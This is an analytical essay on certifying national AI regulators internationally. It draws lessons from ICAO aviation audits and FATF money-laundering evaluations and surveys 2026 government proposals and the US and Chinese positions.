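Aviation already works roughly like this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards for its 193 member states. For decades, members largely took each other's compliance on trust, until ICAO began compulsory audits of all of them in 1999.

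ICAO's auditors examine a state's aviation law, its licensing, its ability to resolve safety problems and five other elements of oversight. ICAO publishes how far the state complies. If the state can't properly oversee its airlines or airports, ICAO can issue a public warning, called a significant safety concern, but it cannot ground aircraft.

National governments impose the penalties for falling short of ICAO's standards. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York, the FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities against those standards. If an authority fails, the FAA puts the country in Category 2, and its airlines can't open new routes to the United States, though they can usually keep their existing flights under closer inspection. Trager and colleagues report that China and the EU have adopted related policies.

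The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add US routes until September 2023, when Mexico regained the top rating after changing its aviation law and strengthening its regulator. Because the FAA rates the national authority rather than individual airlines, the downgrade restricted even well-run Mexican carriers. That gave them good reason to press for reform, and frontier developers might also press for it if they lost sales because of their government's failings.

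The Mexican case suggests that ratings can change what governments do. It is harder to show that a good rating predicts safe flying. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over those 75 years, and ICAO's compulsory audits existed for only the last 20.

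A comparison between countries would be more useful than one over time, but rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as well-staffed regulators. A host therefore needs to know whether the audit predicts accidents better than a country's income does. A regulator can also score well and still fail in a particular case. The United States has scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA certified the 737 MAX with dangerous software.

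Accident records could take decades to show whether certifying AI regulators works. Suppose a certified country has a 5% chance of a serious AI incident each year and an uncertified one has a 10% chance. Researchers would need about 430 country-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten countries in each group, that would take 43 years. An AI certifier would therefore have to test regulators directly, for instance by planting hazards in test models.

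### Money laundering: strict laws, weaker practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit it for about two weeks and write a report, which the members then discuss and adopt. The assessors grade the laws and how well they work separately, using 11 outcomes for the second grade. Trager and colleagues would copy this method for the IAIO. The method would suit AI because the main regimes look much more alike on paper than in practice.

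A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks then check customers and payments from listed countries more closely, so private companies impose much of the punishment. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

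Governments respond to this pressure. In a 2019 study of FATF's blacklists, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, in which 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also note that the amount of money laundering is hard to measure, so it is hard to say whether the new laws reduced it.

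*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether firms that set up companies actually follow international standards requiring them to identify their customers. The researchers posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking to set up companies whose owners nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so a host that judged these countries by reputation would have ranked them in the wrong order.

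FATF also works too slowly to be a model for AI oversight. Its fourth round of evaluations began in 2013 and took more than a decade, but an AI certifier would need to review each country every year or two.

### Are the ratings politically biased?

The lists don't simply punish the enemies of powerful countries. The FAA put Israel, a close American ally, in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012. FATF has grey-listed Malta, an EU member, and Türkiye, one of its own members. ICAO publicly flagged Russia in 2022, when Russian airlines were flying foreign-owned aircraft that Russia had registered a second time.

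What happens after an assessment gives better evidence of bias. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to reveal who owns companies, which fits what the fake customers had found, but did not put the country on its grey list. FATF could say that it was following its general rules, because American results in other areas were good. But those rules let a large financial centre keep a serious weakness for years, and it is hard to imagine banks treating American customers as suspect even if the country had been listed.

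FATF raised the American grade in 2024 because Congress had passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. An AI host could likewise end up relying on an outdated certificate if a new administration dropped the rules that assessors had based it on.

Governments also lobby over individual cases. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan did have gaps in its laws, so this doesn't prove the listing was wrong, but it shows why a country might distrust a process in which its rivals vote.

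Membership can also be political. Taiwan is not a member of ICAO because China objects, so ICAO does not audit it in its own right. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and an AI organisation inside the UN system would probably leave it out too. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. They would reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, and balance them with seats for countries that only use AI. Reserved seats might persuade the United States to join, but the countries with most to lose from a bad rating would then help run the organisation that rates them.

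An AI certifier could limit the bias by keeping its assessors separate from governments. The assessors could publish their report before any member votes on it, and the certifier could publish the votes. A host could then read an unfavourable report on the United States even if the members had refused to act on it.

### Who signed what in 2026

Governments came closer to proposing such a body in the autumn of 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. It also asks for independent evaluation with sufficient access, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It doesn't specify whether the institution would verify companies, regulators or both.

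Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed by 21 September. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, but Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

Three of those six, Britain, France and Japan, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to the text published by the Dutch government, they will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They will also set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They want the network of government AI institutes to help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible", and they will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

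| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Paris Declaration only | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
| Neither, when the lists appeared | The United States, China and India, among others |

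The Paris Declaration would help a certifier because comparable reports are easier to assess. But it doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a government's evaluations are any good. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign it.

Canada has a more concrete plan for a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts in September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis.

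Vouching for regulators and testing AI models are different jobs. The Financial Stability Board brings national regulators together, agrees standards with them and has members review one another's rules. Its decisions aren't binding, and it doesn't examine individual banks before they launch a product. A similar board for AI could vouch for regulators, much like the IAIO but without the trade bans. A board that tested models itself, as Solomon describes, would need its own evaluators, access to unreleased models and strong security. The first kind of board is easier to set up, and both the United States and China already belong to the Financial Stability Board.

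Solomon told reporters on 3 December that governments need to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Uuk reports that the open letter from three civil-society groups calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asked EU leaders to back the board. Britain may also take up the issue, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

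### What Washington and Beijing say

The US government objects to the principle. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration argues that international bureaucracy would slow the technology down and that sovereign countries should set their own rules. The United States also has a practical reason to be wary, because it has the most valuable AI secrets and so the most to lose if international assessors leak them or if rivals use the organisation to delay American models.

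Trump has favoured a looser arrangement with the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An outside body could certify little on that basis, because each company would in effect set its own standard.

China's stated position is almost the reverse. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports an international AI institution within the UN framework and calls for testing based on risk levels. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. But the Chinese proposals put more weight on development and equal access to AI than on outside checks of Chinese developers. China also opposes using chip controls to hold back other countries, and these controls are the main penalty in Belfield's scheme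 and an important one in Trager and colleagues'.

The two governments therefore object to different parts of the plan. A body that only published assessments would meet some of China's objections to trade penalties, and one without binding powers would meet some of America's objections. Neither concession would ensure that assessors could see anything important. Trager and colleagues recognise this difficulty, arguing that the great powers largely wanted the same thing in aviation and nuclear power, whereas in AI each might use an inspection system to learn about its rivals' best companies.

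If both countries stay outside, certification loses most of its value. The remaining members could certify Canada, where Cohere is based, or France, where Mistral is based. They could also certify Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, once Britain has a law to assess. But countries such as Kenya and Norway would still lack an independent assessment of the oversight behind Fable, GPT and the leading Chinese models. If the members applied the IAIO's trade rules strictly, they would have to ban those models and every product built with them.

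### Could market access bring them in?

Trager and colleagues reply that states would join because they want to sell to one another. Some evidence supports this. They cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those linked to trade or finance were much more likely to succeed. Mexico fixed its aviation oversight to regain American routes, and China let American inspectors examine its audit firms when its companies were about to be delisted from American stock exchanges.

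In both cases, the United States was the market that others wanted to enter, but an AI coalition would have to put pressure on the United States itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 hosts each provide 2% of American developers' revenue, and that meeting the international standards would cost those developers 10% of their total revenue. A single host could threaten only a 2% loss, so the developers would rather leave its market than comply. Six hosts acting together could threaten a 12% loss, which would give the developers a reason to ask Washington to join.

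Carrying out the threat would also hurt the hosts, because their banks and hospitals would lose the best models. A developer that doubted they would do it could wait. The US government could also retaliate, as the June export controls on Fable showed. The coalition has some leverage of its own, since the Netherlands signed both texts and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government seems very unlikely to withhold those machines to force the United States into an AI agreement.

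A milder rule would be more believable. Hosts could let developers from certified countries skip most national checks, and run their own tests on models from uncertified ones. If the United States stayed outside, Anthropic could still sell Fable in Norway, Kenya and Canada, but it would have to go through each country's tests separately. The penalty would be delay instead of a ban, and hosts could limit the delay by testing only the most capable models. They would need enough evaluators, perhaps in a shared team, or the delay would hurt them as much as the developer.

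The milder rule should also be easier to defend in a trade dispute. Trager and colleagues explain that World Trade Organization judges would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think the import and export controls they propose would probably pass if the controls reduced the risk. But testing a model directly is an obvious alternative to banning it, so a total ban looks more vulnerable than they suggest.

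Developers might support certification even if their governments don't. Complying with different rules in every country is expensive, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not. The politics in Washington may be changing too. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU failed to win Trump over and now hopes his party's losses in the November midterms will make a global pact more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

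The United States wouldn't have to sign a treaty to get a certificate. FATF was created without one, and Trager and colleagues say their scheme doesn't need one either, since members would enforce it through their own trade laws. But the United States would need oversight that an assessor could certify, and its federal tests are still voluntary. Congress could change that with a law like the Schatz–Warner bill. An international body could then assess American oversight much as the FAA rates foreign aviation authorities, if Washington let the assessors in.
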